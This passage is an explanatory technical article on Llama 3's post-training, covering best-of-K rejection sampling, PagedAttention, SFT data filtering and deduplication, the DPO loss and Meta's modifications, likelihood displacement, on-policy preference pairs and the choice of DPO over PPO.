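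Liu and colleagues object that this method "trusts the reward model too much", and recommend a larger β when the reward model is less reliable. In experiments with a 770-million-parameter model, training on preference pairs sampled with their method beat both DPO on existing human comparisons and a related method that used pairs from the SFT model. Those results concern preference pairs, so they don't show that Meta would have obtained better SFT data with their method.

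### What more samples add

If the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of 10 responses is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and that of the best of 30 is 2.04 above. Tripling the number of responses adds only half a standard deviation. Each new response takes about as much compute to generate as the last but is less likely to be the best so far. That chance is 1 in 11 for the 11th response and 1 in 31 for the 31st.

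| Responses per prompt (K) | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible win rate against a single response | Highest possible divergence from the policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95.2% | 2.05 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 96.8% | 2.43 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the limits on win rate and divergence. The win rate, as judged by the reward model, can't exceed K/(K + 1). If we draw K + 1 responses and set one aside as the opponent, the best of the other K loses only if the opponent is the best of them all, which has a probability of 1/(K + 1) when there are no ties.

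A larger K is more useful on hard prompts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 10 samples have a 40% chance of including a correct solution, while 30 samples have a 79% chance. A correct solution still has to get the highest reward model score to be selected.

The table shows expected gains in score, and quality will rise by less. If score and quality are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, the highest-scoring of 10 responses will on average be 0.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the highest-scoring of 30 will be 1.02 above it.

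The same calculation can estimate how much a reward model's preference for length affects the SFT data. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length in the older reward models they tested. At those correlations, the best of 10 responses would be about 0.85 to 1.1 standard deviations longer than average, and the best of 30 would be 1.1 to 1.5 longer. At the correlation of 0.10 that Fein and colleagues measured in newer models, the best response would be only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations longer. Meta's reward model could be anywhere in this range.

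### How far selection moves from the policy

Choosing the best of K also makes the selected responses less typical of the policy that wrote them. To measure this, let *u* be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of K, its probability density is K × *u*^(K−1), which favours high values. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. Since the average of log *u* for the best of K is −1/K, this gives:

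divergence ≤ log K − (K − 1)/K

For a whole response, the limit is 1.40 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms) when K = 10 and 2.43 when K = 30. Spread over the 284 tokens of an average response in Meta's preference data, 2.43 nats is less than 0.01 per token.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is only an upper limit. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The best of 10 samples is almost always the higher-scoring output, so the true divergence is just under log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is half of what the formula gives. Drawing more samples can never raise it above log 2.

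The formula is accurate when the policy is very unlikely to write the same response twice, as with a long explanation. It can give far too high a value for prompts with short, predictable answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave a clear overestimate at about 20 samples.

Rejection sampling can't make any response more than K times as likely as it was before, because the density K × *u*^(K−1) is never greater than K. If the policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, rejection sampling with K = 30 will select it for at most about one prompt in 333. Rejection sampling mostly brings the model's typical response closer to the best it already writes, so Meta needed other data for tasks the model almost never gets right.

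This partly answers the objection from Liu and colleagues, since a modest K limits how far the selected responses can drift even though the reward model chooses them. Beirami and colleagues also find that choosing the best of K comes close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence. But that win rate is measured with the same reward model, so the result doesn't protect against errors in its scores. The limit on drift also doesn't apply to the finished SFT model, because Meta starts from the pre-trained checkpoint and also trains on other data.

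Meta could instead have sampled until a response reached a fixed score. According to the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, a threshold that one response in ten passes would require ten draws on average and give a win rate of 95%, compared with at most 90.9% for the best of 10. However, the divergence would rise from at most 1.40 nats to 2.30. A fixed threshold would also work poorly with Meta's reward model, because its training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Responses might pass immediately on some prompts and hardly ever on others.

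### System prompts and faster sampling

In later rounds, Meta added system prompts that change the responses before the reward model scores them. These prompts can differ between capabilities, and for code Meta used them to ask for more readable, thorough and specific answers with better documentation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the example of a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. Without the system prompt, the model's code stores a result for every step. The code written with the prompt saves memory by storing only the last two results, and it has comments and clearer variable names.

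A system prompt can shift all K sampled responses towards a style the model rarely uses by default, so the selected response can be more than K times as likely to have that style as a response sampled without the prompt. Meta doesn't say whether it kept these system prompts in the SFT examples. If it removed them, the next model would learn to write in the desired style without being told to.

Drawing up to 30 responses per prompt from a very large model takes a lot of computation, and memory is a major constraint. As a language model generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, this key-value cache takes 800 kilobytes per token and up to 1.6 gigabytes per sequence. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li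 and colleagues, 2023) found that existing systems reserved enough memory for the longest possible output, so only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held data for actual tokens.

PagedAttention, the method they introduced, divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows. This frees memory, so the system can generate more responses at once. In their own tests, throughput was two to four times that of leading systems at the same latency.

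Responses to the same prompt can also share the blocks that hold the prompt. In one experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the prompt took up only 12% of the cache, but Meta's prompts include long conversations. In Meta's preference data, the prompt and earlier turns average 758 tokens in total, and the response averages 284. At those lengths, ten responses that each stored their own copy of the prompt would need space for about 10,400 tokens. With a shared prompt, they would need space for about 3,600, or 65% less. For 30 responses, sharing would reduce the space needed by 70%.

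When memory runs out, the system built by Kwon and colleagues pauses some responses and either moves their cache to slower memory or recomputes it later. Meta wanted to avoid the overhead of moving caches, so it set a maximum output length and started a request only if an output of that length would fit. This gives up some of PagedAttention's flexibility, but a response can finish without being paused once it starts. Meta reports that its overall throughput more than doubled. With the same compute, a team could draw 20 responses per prompt instead of 10, raising the expected best score by about a third of a standard deviation.

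PagedAttention can slow down the attention calculation. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the paged version of FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for this calculation, was up to 37% slower at processing prompts and up to 12% slower at generating text. The slowdown in generation probably matters more for rejection sampling, because the system can process a prompt once and then generate many responses. Meta's figure is for total throughput, so it should already include any such slowdown.

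### What the fine-tuning data contained

Meta doesn't give an overall breakdown of the SFT data by source (rejection sampling, synthetic generation or human curation), but rejection sampling supplied 18.8% of the data for languages other than English. Meta also gives the mix of topics in what it calls its "helpfulness" data, shown here beside the shares from the preference data.

| Type of data | Share of SFT examples | Share of comparisons | Turns | Tokens per example | Tokens in context | Tokens in final response |
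|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 81.99% | 6.3 | 974.0 | 656.7 | 317.1 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 5.89% | 3.1 | 661.6 | 359.8 | 301.9 |
| Code | 14.89% | 6.93% | 2.7 | 753.3 | 378.8 | 374.5 |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | – | 2.3 | 297.8 | 124.4 | 173.4 |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 5.19% | 2.7 | 520.5 | 230.8 | 289.7 |
| Long context | 0.11% | – | 6.7 | 38,135.6 | 37,395.2 | 740.5 |
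| All | 100% | 100% | 4.7 | 846.1 | 535.7 | 310.4 |

The turn and token figures are averages for the SFT data. The context is everything in the conversation before the final response.

The share of reasoning and tools is 3.6 times as large in the SFT data as in the preference data, and the share of code is just over twice as large. Meta could generate large amounts of training data for these skills and check much of it automatically, whereas every comparison needed an annotator. General conversation is harder to check by machine, which may be why it makes up so much of the preference data. Among the specialised skills, only multilingual data has a smaller share in SFT than in the preference data.

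Reasoning and tools responses are also much longer in the SFT data, averaging 302 tokens against 130 in the preference data. One likely reason is that annotators judged tool use message by message, while SFT examples can include full worked solutions. Code responses are shorter in the SFT data, averaging 375 tokens against 463.

A category's share of examples can misstate its weight in training, because longer responses contribute more tokens to the loss. If we count only the final response in each example, code makes up about 18% of the tokens the model is trained to produce, general English 54% and exam-like data 4.5%. Long documents are a tiny share of the examples but about 5% of all tokens, including the context.

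Meta adjusted the data mix in each round to improve results across many benchmarks, so the table describes only the final round.

### Cleaning and scoring the examples

Besides its rules against emojis and exclamation marks, Meta looked for overly apologetic phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". It balanced the proportion of examples containing these phrases instead of deleting all such examples, presumably because an assistant should sometimes apologise.

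Meta then used models to label and score the data. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to sort examples into broad topics such as "mathematical reasoning" and narrower ones such as "geometry and trigonometry". These labels let the team control the mix of subjects as well as the quality of individual examples.

Meta used two tests to identify high-quality examples. An example passed the first if its reward model score was in the top quarter. It passed the second if a Llama 3 checkpoint gave it full marks, on a three-point scale for general English (accuracy, instruction-following and tone or presentation) or a two-point scale for code (finding bugs and meeting the user's intention). The tests often gave different results, and Meta kept examples that passed either one.

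Suppose that, out of 100 examples, 25 pass the reward model's test, 40 pass Llama's, and 15 pass both. Meta's rule keeps the 50 that pass at least one test, while requiring both would keep only 15. Meta reports that combining the scores gave the best recall on its internal test set, meaning that it found the largest share of the good examples. Accepting either score can never give lower recall than using one alone, but it could let through more bad examples. Meta doesn't report how many it let through.

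The reward score has two further weaknesses as a filter. Rejection sampling already selects responses by that score, so filtering by it again lets any bias in the reward model affect the data twice. Meta also doesn't say whether it calculated the top quarter across all prompts or separately for each topic. If it used all prompts, the filter may have favoured kinds of prompt that get high scores.

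Meta also wanted to prioritise examples that were hard for the model, and again used two scores. Llama 3 70B produced the first, called Instag, by labelling the separate intentions in each prompt, on the assumption that more intentions meant a more complex task. A request to summarise a report, translate it and format it as a table would count as harder than a request for a summary alone. Llama 3 produced the second by rating the difficulty of the whole dialogue on a three-point scale. Checking difficulty matters because strict quality filters can remove hard prompts, as one of Meta's code filters did.

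### Removing near-duplicates

The last step removes dialogues that are too similar in meaning. Meta used RoBERTa, a small language model that can turn text into vectors, to cluster complete dialogues. Within each cluster, it sorted the dialogues by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. It then went down the list, keeping a dialogue only if its greatest cosine similarity to those already seen was below a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

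Take three invented dialogues from one cluster, with quality and difficulty each scored from 1 to 3 and a similarity threshold of 0.90:

| Dialogue | Quality × difficulty | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: why the sky is blue and sunsets are red | 3 × 3 = 9 | – | 0.95 |
| B: why the sky is blue | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.95 | – |
| C: why the sky is blue on Earth but black on the Moon | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

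Meta's procedure keeps dialogue A, which comes first, and removes B because it is too similar to A. Whether C stays depends on what Meta's description means by "seen so far". If the phrase includes removed dialogues, which is the literal reading, the procedure also removes C, because its similarity to B is 0.92. If it includes only kept dialogues, C stays, because its similarity to A is only 0.80. The literal reading removes more data and can leave a cluster without any example of a topic like the Moon's black sky.

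The product of the quality and difficulty scores determines which of several similar dialogues is kept. A hard dialogue of middling quality (2 × 3 = 6) would rank above an excellent easy one (3 × 1 = 3). An easy dialogue can still be kept despite a low score if no higher-ranked dialogue is too similar to it.

Clustering also greatly reduces the number of comparisons. A million dialogues form about 500 billion pairs, but splitting them into 1,000 clusters of equal size leaves only about 500 million pairs to compare. However, if two similar dialogues fall into different clusters, both stay in the data. Meta doesn't report its similarity threshold, how much data this step removed, or how it combined its quality scores into one number and its difficulty scores into another.

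### Settings for supervised fine-tuning

Meta used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the 8,500 to 9,000 SFT steps of its largest models. Each step updates the weights once after processing a batch of examples, and the learning rate controls the size of the update. The rate was one-eighth of the 8 × 10⁻⁵ peak used to pre-train the 405B model. These settings worked across rounds, so Meta could change the data mix without searching for new settings each time.

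Meta doesn't report the batch size or the total number of SFT examples, so we can't tell from the number of steps how much data the model saw. Meta did generate more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples for SFT. If all of them were in the final mix, which was 14.89% code, the mix would contain at least 18 million examples, or about 2,000 per step for a single pass. The real figure may be much lower, since Meta generated data over several rounds and pruned it. Even so, the dataset is much larger than the 27,540 human-written examples in Llama 2's first SFT stage.

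## Direct Preference Optimization on pairs from recent models

Each round of Llama 3's post-training ends with DPO, which starts from the new SFT model and trains it on the annotators' preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to pursue PPO's goal and tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Meta applied it to a model almost 70 times as large and made two changes to the loss.

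### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised reward as PPO. For a single prompt, the goal is to find the policy π with the highest average value of

r(y) − β × (log π(y) − log π₀(y))

over its own responses y, where r(y) is the reward and, as before, π₀ is the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a known formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

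The probability of a response under π* is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and divided by Z. Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. No policy can do better than π* on the average that PPO maximises, because that average equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise.

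Of the two explanations of the blue sky, the marble story has a reward of 1.2 and the dry paragraph has a reward of 0.4. If these are the only possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, the best policy gives the marble story a probability of 69% when β is 1 and 99.97% when β is 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

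r(y) = β × (log π*(y) − log π₀(y)) + β log Z

They then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*:

loss = −log σ(β × [(log π(chosen) − log π₀(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π₀(rejected))])

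This is the same loss that Meta uses for its reward model, except that the score is now β × (log π − log π₀), the policy's *implicit reward*. Under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form by adding a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adding this constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

DPO and PPO share this optimum only in theory. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that reaching it would take data covering all possible responses and unlimited computation. Meta's pairs cover two or three responses per prompt, and the loss doesn't directly control the probability of any others.

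### Meta's settings and a worked example

Meta set β to 0.1 and the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, the same rate as in SFT. It doesn't report the batch size, the number of steps or the number of pairs.

Suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −100. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the difference in the brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −102 and the rejected one −112. The chosen response has lost 2 and the rejected one 12, a difference of 10. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

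By DPO's measure this is good progress, but the chosen response is now about seven times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −95 and the rejected one had fallen to −105. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that DPO optimises the relative margin between the two responses and does not directly constrain how likely either one is.

Each training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with the same weight on both. The weight is β × σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the chosen one), which is 0.05 at the start of the example and 0.027 at the end. If the policy had moved 10 in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.073. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler version without this weighting could make the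 model degenerate.

The push gets weaker as the policy learns a pair but never reaches zero. If many annotators had judged each pair and 69% preferred the chosen response, the loss would be lowest at a difference of 8 in log-probability. With only one judgement per pair, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

### The added likelihood term

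Meta added the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, the same loss used in SFT, to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.2. Meta says this preserved formatting and kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely. For the method, it cites *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, several of whom worked at FAIR, Meta's research lab.

In that method, the added term is the negative log-probability of the chosen response divided by its length in tokens. Meta calls its own version "similar" but doesn't say whether it also divides by length. The choice makes a large difference, as the worked example shows if the chosen response has 284 tokens, the average in Meta's preference data:

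| Loss | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.693 | 0.313 | −0.380 |
| With the added term, not divided by length | 20.693 | 20.713 | +0.020 |
| With the added term, divided by length | 0.764 | 0.385 | −0.378 |

With the division, the penalty for making the chosen response less likely is only 0.0014. If the division were removed, the total loss would rise slightly, so training would no longer favour this change.

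Meta probably divided the added term by length. Without that division, the term would push the chosen response up with a constant weight of 0.2, while the weight in DPO can never exceed β, or 0.1. Training would then mostly imitate the chosen responses, with a weaker push against the rejected ones. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same method, also divides by length, and reports that the added term improved on plain DPO in its setting.

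Once divided by length, the added term has a weight of only 0.0007 for a 284-token response, about one-seventieth of DPO's weight at the start. It could still matter, because DPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, and these effects partly cancel on content the two share, while the added term only raises probability. Its weight also stays constant as DPO's shrinks, and the two weights would be equal once the difference in log-probability between the responses had grown by about 50.

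Pang and colleagues give the best evidence that such a term can help. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama 2-Chat 70B, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. One iteration of training on these pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8% with plain DPO and to 73.1% with the added term. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the added term.

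SFT on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%. It also made the rejected solutions more likely, presumably because they resembled the chosen ones. Starting DPO from this SFT model didn't help either. Accuracy was 60.3%, and the chosen solutions lost even more probability. Llama 3's post-training also applies DPO after SFT on selected responses.

However, Pang and colleagues gave the term a weight of 1, five times Meta's, after trying values from 0.25 to 2. Both teams used a β of 0.1, but Pang and colleagues' learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ was about one-fourteenth of Meta's. They also tested the method on problems with checkable answers, whereas most of Meta's pairs come from general conversation. Meta says the term helped Llama 3 but published no comparison with and without it.

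### Leaving out the formatting tokens

Llama 3's chat format uses special header tokens to give the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens to mark where it ends. Meta excluded both kinds from the DPO loss, in both the chosen and the rejected response. When it had included them, models sometimes repeated text at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

Meta hypothesizes that tokens common to both responses create a conflict, because the loss pushes the probability of the same token up in one response and down in the other. A header that comes right after the prompt can't cause this conflict, because its context is identical in both responses and its log-probabilities cancel exactly. The conflict can arise only after the texts diverge, so the termination token at the end is its most likely source.

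Suppose the policy gives this token a probability of 0.9 at the end of both responses. Lowering it to 0.09 after the rejected response would reduce that response's log-probability by 2.3 and the loss from 0.69 to 0.58, without changing the content. This single token would account for more than a quarter of the improvement in the earlier example. If the lower probability carried over to other responses, the model would fail to stop when it should and might start repeating itself. DPO also favors raising the token's probability after the chosen response, which could carry over too and cause the abrupt endings.

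Masking removes these incentives, but the model still has to end its messages correctly. The likelihood term may help, since Meta credits it with preserving the format. That would make most sense if the term still included the special tokens, and Meta describes masking them only for the DPO loss.

### Why chosen responses become less likely

Later work has found the decline in many settings. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. Few practical runs repeat their data so often, but *ACPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in vision-language models, where the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined.

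Some decline is built into the method, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. The average of log π − log π₀ over responses written by the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. The reference model's responses therefore lose log-probability on average. If the chosen responses are typical of that model, they will probably lose some too, although they could still gain if other responses lost more.

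The similarity between the two responses also matters, because when they have a lot in common, a training step that makes the rejected response less likely can make the chosen one less likely too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement* and predict it with a score computed from the model's internal vectors. For each response, they add up the vectors the model uses to predict its tokens. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum.

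Razin and colleagues then trained models, including Llama 3 8B, on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. High-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Pal and colleagues had attributed such drops in probability to pairs that differ by only a few edits, but Razin and colleagues found that edit distance didn't predict them. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

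Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this objective, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy gives both responses in the pair at most 37% of their reference probability, a fall of at least 1 in log-probability. The proof concerns the optimum, so we can't use it to predict how far a particular training run will go. Their alternative loss uses a different penalty, which in effect raises β for a response as it becomes less likely.

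Whether the decline does harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. If the marble story loses probability to nearly identical stories, the decline is harmless. But when Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word response, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to respond with "No", "Never" or "Maybe". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that mathematics is especially vulnerable because few responses are correct, so the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

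Razin and colleagues tried to make the April Llama 3 8B Instruct model refuse more unsafe requests by training it with plain DPO on pairs of its own responses. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and making one refusal less likely seems to have moved probability from refusing to complying. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores worked better, raising the refusal rate well above its starting point.

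Meta's recipe partly protects against both problems by using an SFT term and dropping pairs in which the annotator saw little difference. But its filter measures difference in quality, while the score used by Razin and colleagues measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. An annotator might rate one of two nearly identical solutions "significantly better" because the other ends with the wrong number. Meta's edited responses could create similar pairs, since fixing one sentence gives a clear preference between two otherwise identical texts. Meta doesn't say whether it used such pairs in DPO.

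### Why only the latest pairs

Meta writes in one place that DPO "primarily" used recent batches of pairs and in another that it used "only" the latest, so a few older pairs may have remained. Either way, Meta aimed to train on responses similar to the current policy's.

In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference model itself. They recommend that developers who use somebody else's pairs first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the data.

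Old pairs can also lack examples of the current model's faults. For example, if the newest Llama 3 began to end every explanation with a quiz, and the first-round pairs contained no quizzes, DPO on those pairs could reach a very low loss without removing the habit. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) proves that DPO can drive the loss on a fixed dataset to zero by suppressing the rejected responses in it, even if the policy gives high probability to a bad response outside the dataset. Sampling from the current model makes such a response likely to appear in a comparison and be rejected.

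*P²-DPO* (2026) also argues that a chosen response with almost no probability under the reference model produces almost no gradient, because its implicit reward becomes huge. This seems wrong for the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical and the implicit reward is therefore zero, however unlikely the response is. The gradient could fade only after the policy had made that response far more likely.

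Meta's pairs are on-policy in a loose sense. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the current policy or a recent checkpoint, and the previous round's models arguably qualify. The new SFT model should also resemble those models, because it is trained partly on responses from the best of them.

The preference pairs are strictly off-policy. Two different models from the previous round wrote the responses in each pair, most of those models had already been trained with DPO, and an annotator may have edited the chosen response. Even if the pairs had matched the SFT model perfectly, the policy would move away from them during DPO because it generates no new responses until the run ends.

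### Experiments with on-policy and static pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two iterations on either on-policy pairs, which the model itself had written, or static pairs by other models. The same reward model labelled both kinds. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Model | Before DPO | Static pairs once | On-policy pairs once | Static pairs twice | Static, then on-policy |
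|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama 3 improved three times as much from one iteration on its own pairs as from one on static pairs, and it reached 44.5% after two on-policy iterations. Zephyr learned more from the static pairs in the first iteration, and its own pairs became more useful only in the second. Phi-2 got worse in its first iteration on its own pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples of better responses, while a model that already writes well learns more by comparing its own responses.

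Other experiments fit this explanation. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5 72B worked better than on-policy pairs for a lightly tuned Mistral model, but worse for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM 9B for several languages and found that another model's pairs improved it by at most 1.7 points, while the model's own pairs improved it in 10 of 14 settings. By the later rounds, Llama 3 was a strong model that had already been through extensive SFT, so it should also have benefited from its own responses, though the case is weaker for the first round.

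The benefit may depend on the task. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy pairs help mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. If so, recent pairs would matter less for the 82% of Meta's comparisons that were general English. But the large gains for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, suggest otherwise.

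Pairs in which the model wrote only one of the responses can also be a problem. In mathematics experiments in *3D-Properties* (2024), accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower when the chosen solution came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model than when the model wrote both. Meta's edited responses are a milder case, because the annotator starts from a model's response.

Tajwar and colleagues explain that on-policy sampling should help most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model, because repeated sampling lets the policy move towards them step by step. If the best responses are already likely, training on existing data can work well. Rejection sampling and SFT make good responses more likely before DPO begins, which may have reduced Meta's need for pairs from the very latest model.

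The off-policy pairs in these experiments come from different models or from human solutions, whereas Meta's older pairs came from earlier versions of Llama 3. Meta's older pairs were probably closer to the current policy, so the experiments may overstate what Meta gained by leaving them out. Meta doesn't report how many pairs remained, so any harm from training on fewer pairs is also unknown.

### The version for images and video

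Meta also built adapters that let Llama 3 process images and video, and trained them with a modified form of DPO. Every week, it updated the pool of models that wrote the responses. As with text, it kept only recent batches of human comparisons. A batch counted as too old if, for example, the underlying pre-trained model had changed. Meta also used candidates that lost in rejection sampling as additional rejected responses, which were close to the current policy.

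Another change concerned the reference model. Meta found that it was better to update this model during training than to keep it frozen throughout. Every *k* steps, it moved the reference model's weights towards the policy's with an exponential moving average:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

If α were 0.1, for example, each update would move the weights a tenth of the way to the policy's. Meta gives no values for α or *k*. It reports that the change helped the model learn more from the data and improved human evaluations, but not by how much.

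Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the same idea on text, either blending the weights at every step or replacing the reference model completely at fixed intervals. In the worked example, a replacement would make −102 and −112 the new starting values. The loss would return to 0.69 and the weight of the push would rise from 0.027 to 0.05, so the pair would have as much influence as it did at the start. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this can help a run get out of a phase in which the chosen responses keep losing probability. In a small artificial problem, updating the reference model did make the chosen sequences more likely.

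With Llama 3 8B, their method raised the win rate by 9.5 points over ordinary DPO on a chat benchmark. With Pythia 2.8B, it worked best with α at 0.5 to 0.6, or when the reference model was completely replaced every 512 steps. However, the penalty no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model. If the policy learns an error from noisy preferences, the error enters the reference model too. The same can happen when developers carry a reference over from one round to the next.

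Meta reports that DPO improved on the SFT model in human evaluations in every iteration of its vision training. It doesn't report the same for the text model, or say whether it tried updating the reference model during the text model's DPO training.

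## Why Meta chose DPO over PPO

In April 2024, Meta said that PPO and DPO together had greatly improved reasoning and coding, but by July it had dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions PPO only as an algorithm the team "explored". Meta doesn't say what had changed since April, or how much of the earlier improvement came from PPO. Comparing the April and July models doesn't isolate PPO's effect, because Meta also changed the supported languages, the context window and the training data.

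Meta gives four reasons for its choice in the July paper:

1. Reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable.
2. They are harder to scale.
3. DPO needed less compute for large models.
4. DPO performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a request for more than 400 words.

Meta mentions stability and scaling in the introduction, as part of a general preference for simple methods. For the same reason, it chose a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token, over a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. Meta based its claims about compute and performance on its own experiments, but it published no training times, no scores for a model trained with PPO and no description of the comparison. Readers can therefore check its reasons only against other teams' experiments, which used much smaller models.

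### Models in memory

PPO usually needs four models, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. PPO adds a reward model to score finished responses and a value model to predict, from an unfinished response, how much reward is still to come. The gap between predicted and actual reward determines which tokens become more likely. PPO training runs all four models but updates only the policy and the value model.

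A model in training takes far more memory than one that only runs, because the training software also stores gradients and running averages for every weight. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for one that only runs. If every model had 405 billion parameters, the totals would be:

| Method | Models in training | Models that only run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
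| DPO | policy | reference | 7.3 TB |
| PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 14.6 TB |
| Online RL without a value model | policy | reference, reward | 8.1 TB |

On this estimate, PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, or about 180 processors with 80 GB each instead of about 90. The real numbers would be higher, since the estimate leaves out the memory for the text. The extra memory is a burden, but hardly prohibitive for a company that pre-trained the model on 16,000 processors. Smaller reward and value models would narrow the gap.

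The last row matters because PPO was not the only alternative to DPO. Some online methods compare several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model, and they need only about 10% more memory than DPO. Apple used one such algorithm for its foundation models, which Lambert discusses alongside Llama 3.1 in Interconnects. Meta refers only to "on-policy algorithms such as PPO", so it is unclear whether it tried any of these methods.

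### Time spent generating

Sampling is a bigger burden for PPO than memory. DPO trains on responses that already exist, so the model can process all the tokens of a response in one pass. PPO has to generate each response first, one token at a time, which takes 284 sequential passes at the average response length in Meta's preference data.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) report training times for Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, on about 61,000 preference pairs. DPO took 9 hours for three passes over the data. PPO took about three days for a single pass over the prompts, plus about 10 hours beforehand to train the reward model. Generating responses took more than 95% of the PPO time. They didn't set out to measure compute and used two sizes of machine, so the ratio of roughly eight to one is only a guide.

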